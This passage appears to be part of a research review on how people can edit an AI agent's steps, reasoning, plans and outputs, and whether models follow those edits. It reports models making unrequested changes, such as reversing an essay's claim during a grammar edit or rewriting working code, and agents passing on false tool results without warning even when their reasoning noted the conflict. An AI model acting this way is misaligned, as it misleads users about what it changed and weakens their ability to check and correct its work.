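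Even the software's own state may be only partly restored. For a web-browsing agent, AGDebugger records the page's address and how far down the agent had scrolled. It doesn't record the programs running inside the page or anything stored on the remote site, because these would be cumbersome to save and probably impossible to restore. Epperson and colleagues call this "good enough", since the agent looks at the page again before it continues. But an agent that had filled in half of an online form might return to an empty one.

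Coding tools have similar gaps on the user's own computer. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can undo edits it makes with its file-editing tools, but it doesn't track changes it makes by running terminal commands. When developers use Claude Code's file checkpoints in their own programs, a rewind restores the files but not the conversation, so the model may continue from a history that describes changes no longer on the disk. Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI, restores both the files and the conversation, according to its *Checkpointing* documentation. It also saves the action it was about to take and proposes it again, so the user can run it, change it or ignore it. Users have to turn checkpointing on.

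A rerun can also repeat an action. If the researcher's system emails the summary to her colleagues as its last step, every correction to the table could send them another email. LangGraph reruns everything after the checkpoint, including requests to outside services, so developers need to guard such steps against unintended repeats.

One option is to let people edit the plan before the agent can act. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) tests a spreadsheet agent that can only read the workbook while the user edits the plan. Users can add, remove, reorder or rewrite steps with no workbook changes to undo, and can then run only part of the plan to test it.

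Another safeguard is to ask for approval just before an irreversible action, as Magentic-UI does for file uploads. Its agent can scroll a page without asking. Clicking a button could open a menu or place an order, so a language model decides whether to ask. If a LangGraph developer builds a pause for approval into the step that sends the email, the pause recurs on every rerun, so the researcher could stop the second email.

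## Does the model follow what the person changed?

An edit can change the final result only if a later step uses the edited item. A spreadsheet formula gets its numbers only from the cells it refers to, but a language model summarizing a literature review usually has several sources. If a person corrects a paper's participant count in a table from 120 to 210, the model may receive the corrected table along with an earlier message that still gives 120. It may also have learned something about the paper in training.

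Designers can get closer to the spreadsheet by giving the later step nothing to work from except the items that a person can edit.

### Answers computed only from named concepts

The clearest example comes from image recognition. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built models that grade arthritis in knee x-rays and identify birds in photographs. An ordinary neural network goes straight from the picture to the answer. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of concepts that people have named in advance, such as bone spurs or a narrow joint space, and then computes the answer from those predictions alone:

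- c = g(x)
- y = f(c)

Here x is the picture, c is the list of concept values and y is the answer. The function f never receives the picture, so a radiologist who replaces a wrong value in c knows the software will compute the new answer from her value and the other concept values.

Suppose a model has two concepts, bone spur (c₁) and narrow joint space (c₂), and reports severe arthritis when the score 2c₁ + c₂ is at least 2. It predicts c₁ = 0.4 and c₂ = 0.9, which gives a score of 1.7, so it reports that the arthritis is not severe. The radiologist sees a bone spur and sets c₁ to 1, which raises the score to 2.9 and changes the decision. If she had instead corrected c₂ from 0.9 to 1, the score would have been 1.8 and the decision would not have changed. The bottleneck guarantees that f uses her value, but f also determines how much that value affects the decision.

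Suppose the model has a second route from the picture to the answer, which Koh and colleagues call a side channel. The rest of the x-ray looks healthy, so the side channel subtracts 1 from the score. After the radiologist's correction the score is 1.9, and the model still classifies the arthritis as not severe. The side channel may have missed the same bone spur, but she cannot correct it there. Developers may include a side channel because a list of concepts is often incomplete and the picture contains other useful information. In another common design, the model predicts the concepts and the answer separately from the picture. Correcting a concept then doesn't change the answer, just as rewriting a logged "thought" in AGDebugger doesn't affect the other agents.

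To test corrections, Koh and colleagues replaced predicted concepts with the values recorded in the data. On x-rays graded from 0 to 3, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. The model whose f was trained on true concept values had the lowest error once all ten concepts were corrected, but it did slightly worse than the models trained differently when nobody corrected anything. A developer may therefore have to choose between a model that is more accurate on its own and one that responds better to corrections.

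### When a concept value carries something extra

If g and f are trained together, g can put extra information into the concept values because that information helps f reach the right answer. Researchers call this leakage. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that the predicted values then encode more than the probability that a concept is present.

In the x-ray example, suppose the model has learned to raise the bone-spur value when it detects cartilage damage, which is not on the list of concepts. For a patient with severe arthritis but no bone spur, it predicts 0.6 for bone spur (c₁) and 0.9 for the other concept, which gives a score of 2.1 and the right answer. The radiologist sees that there is no bone spur and sets c₁ to 0, which lowers the score to 0.9 and makes the answer wrong. Her correction was accurate, but it also erased the only information f had about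 the cartilage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the general point that changing a concept's value may change other information stored in it.

Koh and colleagues found that when they trained a model with very little weight on predicting the concepts correctly, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased its error.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy beyond what a model's concepts should allow. If the best possible predictor would be right 80% of the time given the true concepts, and a model is right 86% of the time using its own predicted concepts, the extra six points must come from something else. The definition exempts models with side channels, which can legitimately exceed the limit. Developers can reduce leakage by giving the concepts more weight in training, as *Leakage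 and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) found, but with too much weight the model may learn the main task poorly.

Leakage doesn't always make corrections fail. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) points to several models that allow leakage and respond to corrections as well as, or better than, models with very little leakage. They can do this if a correction doesn't overwrite the extra information and the model keeps its information about each concept in one place. In the x-ray example, the model would have to store the information about cartilage damage somewhere that changing c₁ doesn't affect.

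### Do corrections help when people make them?

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a large test on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Correcting concepts raised accuracy from 81.7% to 87.1%. It fixed 41% of the wrong answers (d = 0.41 in the earlier reviewer calculation) and changed 2.7% of the right ones (f = 0.027). A correction was therefore about 15 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. At that starting accuracy, corrections improve results overall if this ratio is above about 4.5. In one example, the model labelled a picture "barbershop" because it had wrongly detected a sign with that word on it, and deleting the concept corrected the label.

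In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), the classifier's only input is a written caption, which is closer to the text that people edit in an agent. Adding one concept to the captions of images from the 20 most misclassified classes raised accuracy by 12 to 14 percentage points. However, the researchers took each concept from the image's correct class, so the edit came close to giving the classifier the answer.

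People who don't know the right answer may misjudge a concept, or change it just to see what happens. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) ran what they describe as the first studies of people working with concept bottleneck models on a task. In one, 12 people with dermatology expertise each diagnosed skin conditions from ten images. In the other, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and suggested moves. Of these, 52 could use sliders to change concepts such as the player's hand total, and the suggested move updated automatically.

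The participants' changes usually made the concepts more accurate but mostly did not make the model's answers more accurate. Only 14 of 93 changes in the skin study and 29 of 243 in the blackjack study altered the model's answer. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighted the concepts differently from the participants. This resembles correcting c₂ from 0.9 to 1 in the example above, where the new value is right but makes too little difference.

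The main exception was a blackjack model that the researchers had deliberately made less accurate. Changes to its concepts improved its answers or left them equally accurate. The better blackjack model already had 99.8% of its concepts right on test data, so there was almost nothing to fix, and its answers got worse when people changed its concepts.

These studies are small, and only 7 of the 12 dermatology participants and 23 of the 52 blackjack players changed anything. Many of their changes were not clear corrections. Furby and colleagues classed 45 of the 93 changes in the dermatology study and 160 of the 243 in the blackjack study as "feature adjustments", in which a participant moved a slider part of the way or changed the same concept repeatedly. They also cite an earlier document recommendation system in which people's edits to concept values improved accuracy by 20–47%, so the poor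 results may not apply to other tasks.

### Does the answer depend on the written reasoning?

When a language model reasons in writing before it answers, it normally still has the question as input when it writes the answer. The answer can therefore depend directly on the question as well as on the reasoning. If the model can answer from the question alone, editing the reasoning may make no difference to the answer.

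In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model follows changes to its chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning it writes before answering. The model they tested is now several generations old. In one test, they cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. In another, they had a language model insert a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. One algebra question asked what share of a population own at least four televisions, if 30% own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The inserted mistake changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not one of the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

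The results varied greatly between tasks. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60% of the time for algebra, but less than 10% of the time for three sets of school science questions. Inserting a mistake also had more effect on algebra, which scored 0.52 on a scale from 0 (the answer never changes) to 1 (it always changes), than on the easiest science questions, which scored 0.07. This is probably because the model didn't need the reasoning for easy questions. Without any reasoning, it got 96% of the easiest science questions right but only 28% of the algebra. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models depended less on their reasoning in most of the tasks.

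A changed answer doesn't prove that the model followed the edit, since the new answer could be wrong in some other way. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) therefore tests both whether the conclusion of the reasoning follows from its earlier steps and whether the final answer follows from the reasoning. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tests the link to the final answer by altering the conclusion of the reasoning, then giving a score of 1 if the answer matches the altered conclusion and 0 otherwise. *RFEval* (2026) uses a more lenient test of influence, accepting a change in either the later reasoning or the answer, and separately checks that the two are consistent.

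*LIFT* (2025) measures smaller effects. With a for the original answer and r′ for reasoning in which a different statement replaces one step, the score is

log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

If the replacement lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.9 to 0.3, the score is about 1.1. If it lowers the probability only to 0.88, the score is about 0.02, and editing that step has very little effect. LIFT also fine-tunes the model to make its answers depend more on the steps, which could in principle give a person's edits more effect.

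### Models that recover from altered reasoning

Newer models can repeat an inserted error throughout their reasoning and still give the right answer. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) inserted an arithmetic error such as "3 + 4 = 6" at the start of a model's reasoning and let it continue. In one case, the reasoning carried the error through to a total of $20, but the model then gave the correct answer, $18. On a set of maths word problems, three versions of DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer after wrong reasoning in 55–78% of cases and openly corrected the error in fewer than 6%. A small Qwen3 model openly corrected the error in 43% of cases and reached the right answer after wrong reasoning in another 20%.

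Phan and colleagues tested whether the models recovered because they had memorised the answers to a public set of problems, but the models also recovered on newly written ones. The researchers also hid the question to test whether the models were ignoring the reasoning and solving the problem again from the question. The models still recovered, but this test may not be conclusive, because the reasoning could have repeated enough of the question to solve the problem.

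When no error was inserted, the models rarely recovered from their own mistakes. A right answer followed wrong reasoning in at most 1.9% of cases. A person who corrects such a mistake may therefore improve the answer.

von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested nine open-weight models, whose developers have published the trained parameters. They began with correct reasoning on problems in maths, science and logic, altered it in seven ways at five different points, and had the model continue. The alterations included wrong steps, false facts, random characters and paragraphs from Wikipedia. The models mostly still reached the right answer, though less reliably when they were small or when the change came early. They often wrote "wait" after an alteration and reconsidered, even when the researchers had inserted a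 correct step written by another model.

Accuracy fell more consistently when a language model paraphrased the reasoning so far, without changing its content, than after any other alteration, including inserted errors. The paraphrase had removed many expressions of doubt, and the model continued in the same confident style. About 15% of sentences expressed doubt in the original reasoning, compared with about 8% after a paraphrase. Someone who tidies up a model's reasoning by deleting its expressions of doubt might therefore make the answer worse, although the experiment did not involve human editors.

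These results are reassuring if the person editing makes a mistake, but less so if the person is right and the model is wrong. For instance, the researcher might add a step noting that two of her papers report on the same patients. A model that tends to return to its own answer after a false step might also do so after a true one. This is an inference, because neither study tested replacing a wrong step with a right one, which matters most to someone correcting a model.

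### Interfaces for editing reasoning

Interfaces such as *Vis-CoT* (2025) and Hippo let people intervene in a model's written reasoning. In *Interactive Reasoning* (2025), Pang, Li and colleagues built Hippo to display DeepSeek-R1's reasoning as a tree of topics. A second model, GPT-4o, divides the text into topics and marks places where the user could supply missing information. The user can add, rewrite, delete or regenerate parts of the tree. Hippo then replaces the original reasoning with the edited text, and DeepSeek-R1 writes a new answer.

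The edit to the reasoning is exact, but the model also receives the original question, so its answer may not follow the edit. Hippo highlights the parts of the reasoning tree that correspond to each sentence of the answer, but these highlights don't show that the edit changed the answer. GPT-4o chooses them by comparing meanings, so a sentence can match an edited part of the tree even if the model would have written it without the edit.

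Pang and colleagues asked 16 people to think through everyday dilemmas using Hippo and a plain-text version. Participants could edit the reasoning in both. One dilemma was whether to confront a friend who kept eating their food and using their things without asking. A participant told Hippo that the friend tended to "gaslight", and the new answer included advice on what to do if that happened. The answer appears to have used information that only the participant had, but the study did not measure how often answers followed edits.

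On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the plain-text version. Their satisfaction with the answers did not differ significantly. They rarely edited the reasoning unless Hippo asked them for information, and with plain text only four people typed in their own experiences or opinions. Seven participants felt more cautious reading Hippo's answer than the plain-text version's, and seven felt less cautious. One of those who felt less cautious said she trusted the answer to match her feedback because she had worked on the reasoning. That trust could be misplaced if answers don't always follow edits.

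### False results that agents adopt

People often edit data that a tool has returned, such as search results, and agents may treat this data differently from their own reasoning. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, September 2026) tested 14 models with three tools: a web search, a second language model that summarised documents, and a program that ran code for arithmetic. The researchers replaced the relevant part of each tool's result with something false but plausible. For example, for a question about the German chancellor, the search results named Olaf Scholz, who no longer held the post.

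They first measured how often the false content appeared in the agent's final answer, then looked only at the questions the model had answered correctly without a tool. With six of the models, they also compared false content from a tool with the same content supplied by the user.

| Tool | False content adopted, 14 models | Adopted over the model's own correct answer, 14 models | Adopted from the tool, 6 models | Adopted from the user, 6 models |
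|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68% | 56% | 75% | 77% |
| Summaries by a second model | 40% | 27% | 39% | 37% |
| Arithmetic by running code | 36% | 34% | 40% | 2% |

More capable models had the same problem. On a smaller set of search questions, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 each adopted the false content about half the time. They did so on 33–40% of the questions they had answered correctly without searching.

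A mistake that a person adds to an intermediate output might reach the answer in the same way. If the researcher types a wrong participant count into her table, the agent may repeat the error in the summary even if it would otherwise have given the right number. This is an inference, because Yang and colleagues did not study people editing an agent's work. Their comparison with user-supplied content supports the inference for searches and summaries, but not for arithmetic.

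The difference in arithmetic suggests that the way a tool delivers an edit can affect whether the model accepts it. If a tool presented an edited calculation as the program's own output, much as AGDebugger does with edited messages, the agent might accept a person's mistake that it would have rejected in a message from the user. The comparison is inconclusive because the agents' access to tools and the structure of the conversation also differed.

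The same tendency to use outside information helps when an edit is right. The six models answered only about half of the search questions correctly without searching, but 94% when they were given correct search results. A correction to a list of sources or a table therefore has a good chance of being reflected in the final answer, probably a better chance than a correction to reasoning about a problem the model can already solve.

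An agent's reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it will use an edited result. In the arithmetic runs in which two Qwen models adopted a false result, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88–96% of the time and the correct value 64–73% of the time, but they still gave the user the false number. Across the search and arithmetic runs in which agents adopted false content, only 4% of final answers included a warning.

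Developers can instruct an agent to be more sceptical, but this may also make it less likely to follow correct edits. When Yang and colleagues told the six models to compare search results with what they already knew, the models adopted false content in 68% of cases instead of 75%, but their accuracy with correct results fell from 94% to 91%. When told to investigate conflicts by making further tool calls, the models kept their 94% accuracy with correct results but still adopted false content in 70% of cases.

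## How do direct edits and prompts compare in precision and scope?

When a model has to carry out a correction, it can misunderstand the request or change something else as well, so the correction can go wrong before any later step uses it.

### Mode, scope and level

He and colleagues, who built a prototype called AMBIPOM, classify changes to a plan by mode, scope and level. Mode is whether the user edits the plan directly or gives an instruction. Scope, which they use in a narrower sense, is whether an instruction is global or targeted. Level is the size of the operation. A low-level edit changes one thing, such as the wording of a step or an arrow in the plan's graph, while a high-level edit combines several such changes. For example, merging two steps means writing a new step, redirecting the arrows and deleting the old steps.

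A global instruction lets the model rewrite every step of the plan, while a targeted one limits it to the selected part. The software can join the new part to the rest of the plan only if it has the same inputs and outputs as the old one, which form the part's boundary. For example, if the old part received a list of papers and produced a column called "dose", the new part must do the same.

He and colleagues also tested a route in which the model reads the whole plan but writes a list of edits, Δ, instead of a new plan:

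- Δ = planner(P₀, text)
- P′ = apply(P₀, Δ)

The list of edits might include adding a step 7 and connecting it to step 4. The software leaves steps that aren't in the list unchanged, as when a person edits by hand, but the model can still choose the wrong edits.

### A test on 1,150 broken plans

To compare the routes that use instructions, He and colleagues started from 200 correct plans. Fifty were for arithmetic word problems, and 150 were for questions that required web searches and a calculation, such as finding the average number of chapters in a series of books. The researchers then made 1,150 broken versions of these plans, for example by removing a step or assigning one to the wrong agent. Each came with a written instruction describing the right repair. GPT-4o revised the plans, and GPT-4o-mini carried them out.

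The researchers used four measures. Graph edit distance counts the changes to steps and arrows still needed to reach the correct plan, so 0 is a perfect repair. Semantic similarity compares the wording of the steps, and it was about 0.98 or higher throughout. Stability is the share of unselected steps that stayed the same. Execution accuracy is the share of repaired plans that gave the right answer when the agents ran them, and they measured it only for the arithmetic problems.

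Targeted instructions did best on stability. They left every unselected step unchanged as long as the boundary was fixed, and so did the model-written edits. Under global instructions, 97–100% of unselected steps stayed the same, depending on the type of repair. But the plans that changed least were often the ones that didn't work:

| Repair | Global instruction | Targeted instruction | Targeted, with full plan in view | Model-written edits |
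|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a missing step | 0.860 | 0.128 | 0.378 | 0.268 |
| Reword a step | 0.860 | 0.900 | 0.880 | 0.907 |
| Give a step to another agent | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.720 | 0.860 |
| Merge steps in sequence | 0.860 | 0.857 | 0.900 | 0.370 |
| Merge parallel steps | 0.760 | 0.020 | 0.400 | 0.167 |
| Average | 0.840 | 0.545 | 0.657 | 0.553 |

Nearly all of the average gap between targeted and global instructions comes from adding a step and merging parallel steps, which both require changes to how steps connect. Targeted instructions worked about as well as global ones for rewording a step or merging sequential steps. Each of these figures is based on at most 50 plans, so a difference of a few points means little.

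The figures also leave out plans that the software could not put together. This affects the model-written edits most, where 53 of 250 attempts contained an invalid edit. Counting those as failures would lower their average from 0.553 to about 0.44.

### Why a smaller rewrite can break a plan

One cause is missing context. For a targeted instruction, GPT-4o received only the selected part of the plan and its boundary. He and colleagues withheld the rest on purpose, because irrelevant details can lead the model to break the required format. When they gave it the full plan, accuracy rose from 0.128 to 0.378 for adding a step and from 0.020 to 0.400 for merging parallel steps. Both figures are still far below the accuracy with global instructions, so missing context explains only part of the gap. The wording of the instructions may explain some of the rest, because global instructions identified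 steps by number, while targeted ones referred only to the selected region.

A fixed boundary can also cause problems. Suppose the researcher selects the extraction step and asks for an extra step that converts every dose to milligrams. The summary step is outside her selection and needs a column called "dose". If the model names the converted column "dose_mg", the software can't join the new part to the old plan. If the model also passes on the original column, the plan runs but the summary uses the unconverted doses.

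Letting the model change the boundary meant that more of the revised parts could be joined to their plans, but average accuracy fell from 0.545 to 0.187, or from 0.657 to 0.506 when the model could see the full plan. The worst case was splitting one step into parallel steps, where the average number of changes needed to reach the correct plan rose from 0.16 to 17.18.

When the model writes a list of edits, mistakes build up because each edit assumes that the earlier ones left the plan in a certain state. For example, if the model deletes step 2 before redirecting its arrow, the later edit refers to something that no longer exists. Every list was valid when the repair was to give a step to another agent, which should take a single edit, but only 54% were valid when the repair was to merge steps in sequence. One advantage of the lists is that a person can read them and see where the repair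 went wrong.

High-level operations also had mixed results. When GPT-4o had to work out a merge without a written instruction, it restored the correct structure every time for sequential steps, but none of the merged plans for parallel steps gave the right answer.

### Would a person or a newer model do better?

None of these conditions tested direct edits by a person. GPT-4o made every repair, working from a correct instruction. A direct edit avoids the failures described above because no model writes any part of the plan, but the person has to find the fault, know how to fix it and connect the arrows correctly.

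Even a perfect repair by hand would probably not have scored much higher than a global instruction. When the task was to give a step to another agent, the globally revised plans were almost identical to the correct ones, but accuracy was still 0.860, so the remaining errors probably arose when GPT-4o-mini carried out the plans. If so, the advantage of direct edits in this benchmark is less about accuracy than about users not having to check the whole plan for other changes.

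Real faults are harder to describe than planted ones. In a smaller test, He and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to simulate both kinds of feedback on 51 faulty plans that GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced on its own. By their accuracy figures, global instructions repaired 20 of the plans and targeted instructions repaired one. The simulated user had to work out which part to select, and the faults were often spread across the plan. A person editing by hand would face the same difficulties.

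GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a newer model would probably do better, especially at keeping track of the plan through a list of edits. It might also guess more of the missing context, but it still could not read information it is not given by the software. There would also be fewer faulty plans to repair, since on the same 200 questions GPT-4o-mini produced 28 and GPT-5-mini produced 5.

### Changes that nobody asked for

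*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) directly compares old and new models. The researchers gave 19 models editing tasks on real documents from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each task came with its reverse. For example, a model had to split an accounting ledger into one file per expense category, then merge the files back into a single ledger in date order. A model that makes no mistakes ends up with the original document, so the researchers could measure damage without writing reference answers. They ran ten such pairs in a row, for a total of 20 instructions, without anyone correcting the document in between.

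| Model | Similarity to original after 2 instructions | After 20 instructions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 81% |

The newer models are far better than GPT-4o, which suggests that the AMBIPOM results understate what global instructions can now do. But even the best model lost about a fifth of the document. Results also depend heavily on the kind of document. With Python code, 17 of the 19 models made no significant errors, but the best model reached that standard in only 11 of the 52 fields.

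Most of the damage came from occasional large failures. Pairs of tasks in which a document lost at least ten points accounted for about 80% of the total loss, so a user who finds nothing wrong in the first few edits may still run into a serious error later. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the leading ones mostly altered it, which is probably harder to notice because nothing is visibly missing. Tasks that restructured the whole document, such as splitting and merging, caused more damage than local ones.

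Four models did slightly worse when Laban and colleagues gave them tools for reading files, writing files and running code, even though such tools could let a model change one line and leave the rest of the file alone. GPT-5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%. The researchers describe their setup as basic, and the models tended to write out files rather than run code to edit them, so a better-designed agent might score higher. The scores also combine two kinds of error, since a document can differ from the original because the model did the requested task badly or because it changed something else.

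Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026), in *When Models Edit Too Much*, separate the two. They took 400 short Python functions that worked, planted one or two small bugs in each and asked models to fix them. They therefore knew the smallest possible repair, which in half the cases was a change to a single token (a word, number or symbol in the code). They looked only at repairs that passed the tests and measured how much more the model had changed than it needed to:

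excess = d(model's version, buggy version) − d(correct version, buggy version)

Here d is the number of token changes between two versions, divided by the length of the longer one. Suppose a function has 100 tokens and one is wrong. If a model changes 20 tokens to fix it, the excess is 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19. The excess averaged 0.195 across 50 combinations of model and settings. In one example, changing one line would have fixed the bug, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

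Adding a request to "keep as much of the original code as possible" reduced the average excess to 0.131 and raised the share of repairs that passed the tests by 2.3 percentage points. GPT-5.5 at a high reasoning setting went from 0.299 to 0.159, while Claude Opus 4.7 made few unnecessary changes with or without the request. Without the request, the prompt told models to "fix and complete" the function, and the word "complete" may have encouraged some of the additions.

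Some large repairs are reasonable alternatives to the smallest one, but when Zhu and colleagues had a person check 100 large repairs, about 82% of the clear cases contained unnecessary changes. A model labelled the changes in 530 heavily rewritten repairs, and about a third of the repairs altered the function's outputs or side effects. In an agent's workflow, that could break a later step that relies on the old behaviour, even though the repaired function passes its own tests.

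An unrequested change can reverse an essay's meaning, and essays have no tests that would catch it. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared students' revisions of 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, with revisions by GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model. The models were given the students' drafts and expert feedback on them. They changed the meaning more than the students did, as measured by the distance between numerical representations of the texts. They also tended to move different essays in the same direction, whereas the students' revisions went in many directions. This was true even when the models were told to make minimal edits or only correct the grammar.

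In one grammar edit, the Claude model reversed a student's claim that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons. Its version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but it kept the student's conclusion that America was not ready for the cars. The comparison is a little unfair to the models because the expert feedback covered the essay's claims and evidence as well as its grammar. A model given both this feedback and an instruction to edit only grammar may have followed the feedback and ignored the instruction. All three are also smaller models, and larger ones may be better at editing only the grammar.

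Other studies have found similar problems but do not give a comparable overall measure. *DocMEdit* (2025) tests models on updating facts in documents and lists "unexpected style change" as one of four main types of error. *DocOps* (2026) describes agents that complete a local edit but damage the file's formulas, heading levels or validation rules. A user who checks only the text on screen could miss this damage.

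### Splitting an answer into editable parts

If instructions tend to change too much, one remedy is to give the user smaller pieces to edit. *Componentization* (Lingo, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for chat answers, which usually arrive as one block of text. Suppose a user wants the third paragraph of a five-paragraph email to be more formal. She can copy the email into another program and lose the link to the conversation, or she can ask the model to revise it and risk changes to the other four paragraphs.

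In the MAODchat prototype, a second model splits the answer into components. For an email, these might be the subject line, greeting, each paragraph and signature. Each component has a label, a type and a record of how it relates to the others. The user can rewrite a component by hand, switch it off or have the model regenerate it, and the software then assembles the final text from the components that are on. Rewriting by hand is a direct edit, and regenerating is close to a targeted instruction. Switching a component off is a deletion that the user can easily reverse.

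Lingo and colleagues tried the prototype with four people: an academic, a product manager and two software engineers. Participants liked being able to remove unnecessary introductions and conclusions. They also described generating a long report and switching off everything but the headings to rearrange its structure. But some confused "edit" with "regenerate", a serious mix-up because only one of them is exact. The splitting step also lost some lists and other formatting, so the tool could change the text before anyone edited it. With four participants and no comparison group, the study can't show whether people produced better text with the prototype.

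The prototype also treats components as independent, so if the user reverses a claim in the introduction, the conclusion doesn't change. This is the opposite of over-editing, because too little of the text changes.

*LEDGER* (Wang, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes software that builds a dependency graph of a document. An arrow can link a figure to a paragraph that discusses it, or a definition to a section that relies on it. When a user asks for a change, the software gives the model the target passage and the parts connected to it, then checks references and terms. Across six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, the average consistency score was 76% with this method, compared with 57% when the model saw the whole document but could change only the target passage.

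Seeing the full plan helped in AMBIPOM, where the targeted instructions left out everything outside the selection. LEDGER leaves out mainly text unconnected to the selection, so its result does not necessarily contradict AMBIPOM's. The amount of text was probably not the main reason for the improvement, since the average edit used about 1,800 tokens with the whole document and 1,500 with LEDGER. Pointing out the connections, or checking them afterwards, may have mattered more.

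### Which method suits which change?

A direct edit is best for correcting a single wrong value. If a researcher knows that a study had 210 participants, not 120, she can type the right number in a few seconds and doesn't have to check whether a model changed anything else. A prompt would add little because there is nothing to interpret. Prompting becomes more useful when the same mistake appears in 200 rows. A good compromise then is to have the model write a formula or a short list of replacements, which she can read before ordinary software applies it.

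A missing step is harder to fix, because someone has to connect it to the rest of the plan. In a simple list of steps, she can type the new one in the right place. In a plan with many connections, a global instruction is the better starting point, because it scored 0.860 on this repair, compared with 0.128 for a targeted instruction. She should then compare the old and new plans and fix any stray changes by hand. People in the AMBIPOM user study often combined the two methods this way. A targeted instruction makes sense only if the new step fits entirely within the selected part, or if the tool shows the model what the rest of the plan needs.

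A change of tone throughout a report calls for a global instruction, because a direct edit would mean rewriting most sentences. Regenerating one paragraph at a time leaves the others unchanged, but the new paragraph may clash with those around it, as Wang, Garg and colleagues point out. The main risk is that the model will change the meaning along with the style. To limit this, the researcher can leave the tone until last, ask the model to keep every claim and number, and compare the two versions. The model should not be able to change the table behind the report, so that she still has the correct figures if the new text gets one wrong.

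A rule for all later runs, such as "exclude conference abstracts", belongs in whatever the system reads at the start of each run, whether that is a screening criterion, a saved plan or a file of standing instructions. Deleting the abstracts from today's list fixes only today's review, and a message in the chat may not carry over to the next one. Editing the stored rule combines direct editing with prompting, because the software saves the user's exact words but a model still has to interpret them in every run. If software can check the rule, as it can with a publication date, a filter is more reliable than a written instruction.

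Stored rules also go out of date, and agents may not tell anyone. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) gave coding agents an instruction file that described an old folder layout and asked them to fix a bug. Agents could work around the wrong instruction and fix the bug, but no run corrected the file. Even the final reports that mentioned the mismatch didn't suggest correcting it. The agents weren't asked to maintain the file, so they didn't fail at their task, but the next run would start with the same wrong rule unless a person changed it.

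## Do people work better when they can edit the steps?

A direct edit avoids the misunderstandings an instruction can cause, but someone still has to find what to edit. In the AMBIPOM benchmark, the model always received a correct description of the repair. A researcher checking her own table has no such description, so the benchmark can't show whether editing would improve her review.

User studies can test this, but they measure several things that are easy to confuse. Success is whether the final result is right. Effort is the time, prompts and clicks the work takes, or how demanding people say it was. Felt control is how far people say they could steer the system, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. The researcher might correct three cells by hand, feel in control of her table, and still publish a wrong average because she didn't notice a fourth cell was wrong.

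### When people already know what to change

*DirectGPT* (Masson, Malacria and colleagues, 2024) applies Shneiderman's old idea of acting on objects to a chatbot. The text, code or drawing stays in one place on the screen. The user can select a word and type "synonym", and the model replaces only that word. Unlike in AMBIPOM, the model receives the surrounding passage along with this targeted instruction. The user can also drag objects into a prompt, so that "draw a line from here to there" refers to two exact points, or turn an earlier prompt into a reusable button.

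Twelve people edited passages from novels, short JavaScript functions and simple drawings, using both DirectGPT and a replica of ChatGPT. Both tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. All twelve people had programmed and used ChatGPT before. They had up to three minutes for each task. The tasks showed them what to change, for example by marking words in yellow or displaying a picture to reproduce.

| Average result | DirectGPT | ChatGPT replica |
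|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 56 seconds | 1 minute 57 seconds |
| Tasks that reached the time limit | 8% | 35% |
| Prompts per task | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Words per prompt | 5.8 | 20.0 |
| Closeness to the target, rated by the participant (out of 5) | 4.84 | 3.89 |

Participants also agreed more strongly that the output was easy to control with DirectGPT, by 2.67 points on a five-point scale. DirectGPT saved some time because the model had less to write, but people were still 46 seconds faster per task excluding the time they spent waiting for the model.

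The benefit depended on how hard the object was to describe. Participants rated their edited texts 1.58 points closer to the target with DirectGPT than with the chatbot, but for code the difference was only 0.10 and not significant. Part of a program can be easy to name, as in "the first inner loop", but one participant called it "horrible" to describe a place in a long text by its paragraph and sentence. Prompts were also shorter with DirectGPT because people stopped being polite. Eight of the twelve had written to the chatbot as they would to a person, and some had thanked or encouraged it. For changes to a whole text, such as putting it in the future tense, everyone typed an ordinary prompt without selecting anything.

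Selecting a part also reduced the need to check the result. After the chatbot rewrote a passage, participants struggled to tell whether it had changed anything else, and one called this "basically impossible". When they selected a word in DirectGPT, the software left the rest of the text unchanged.

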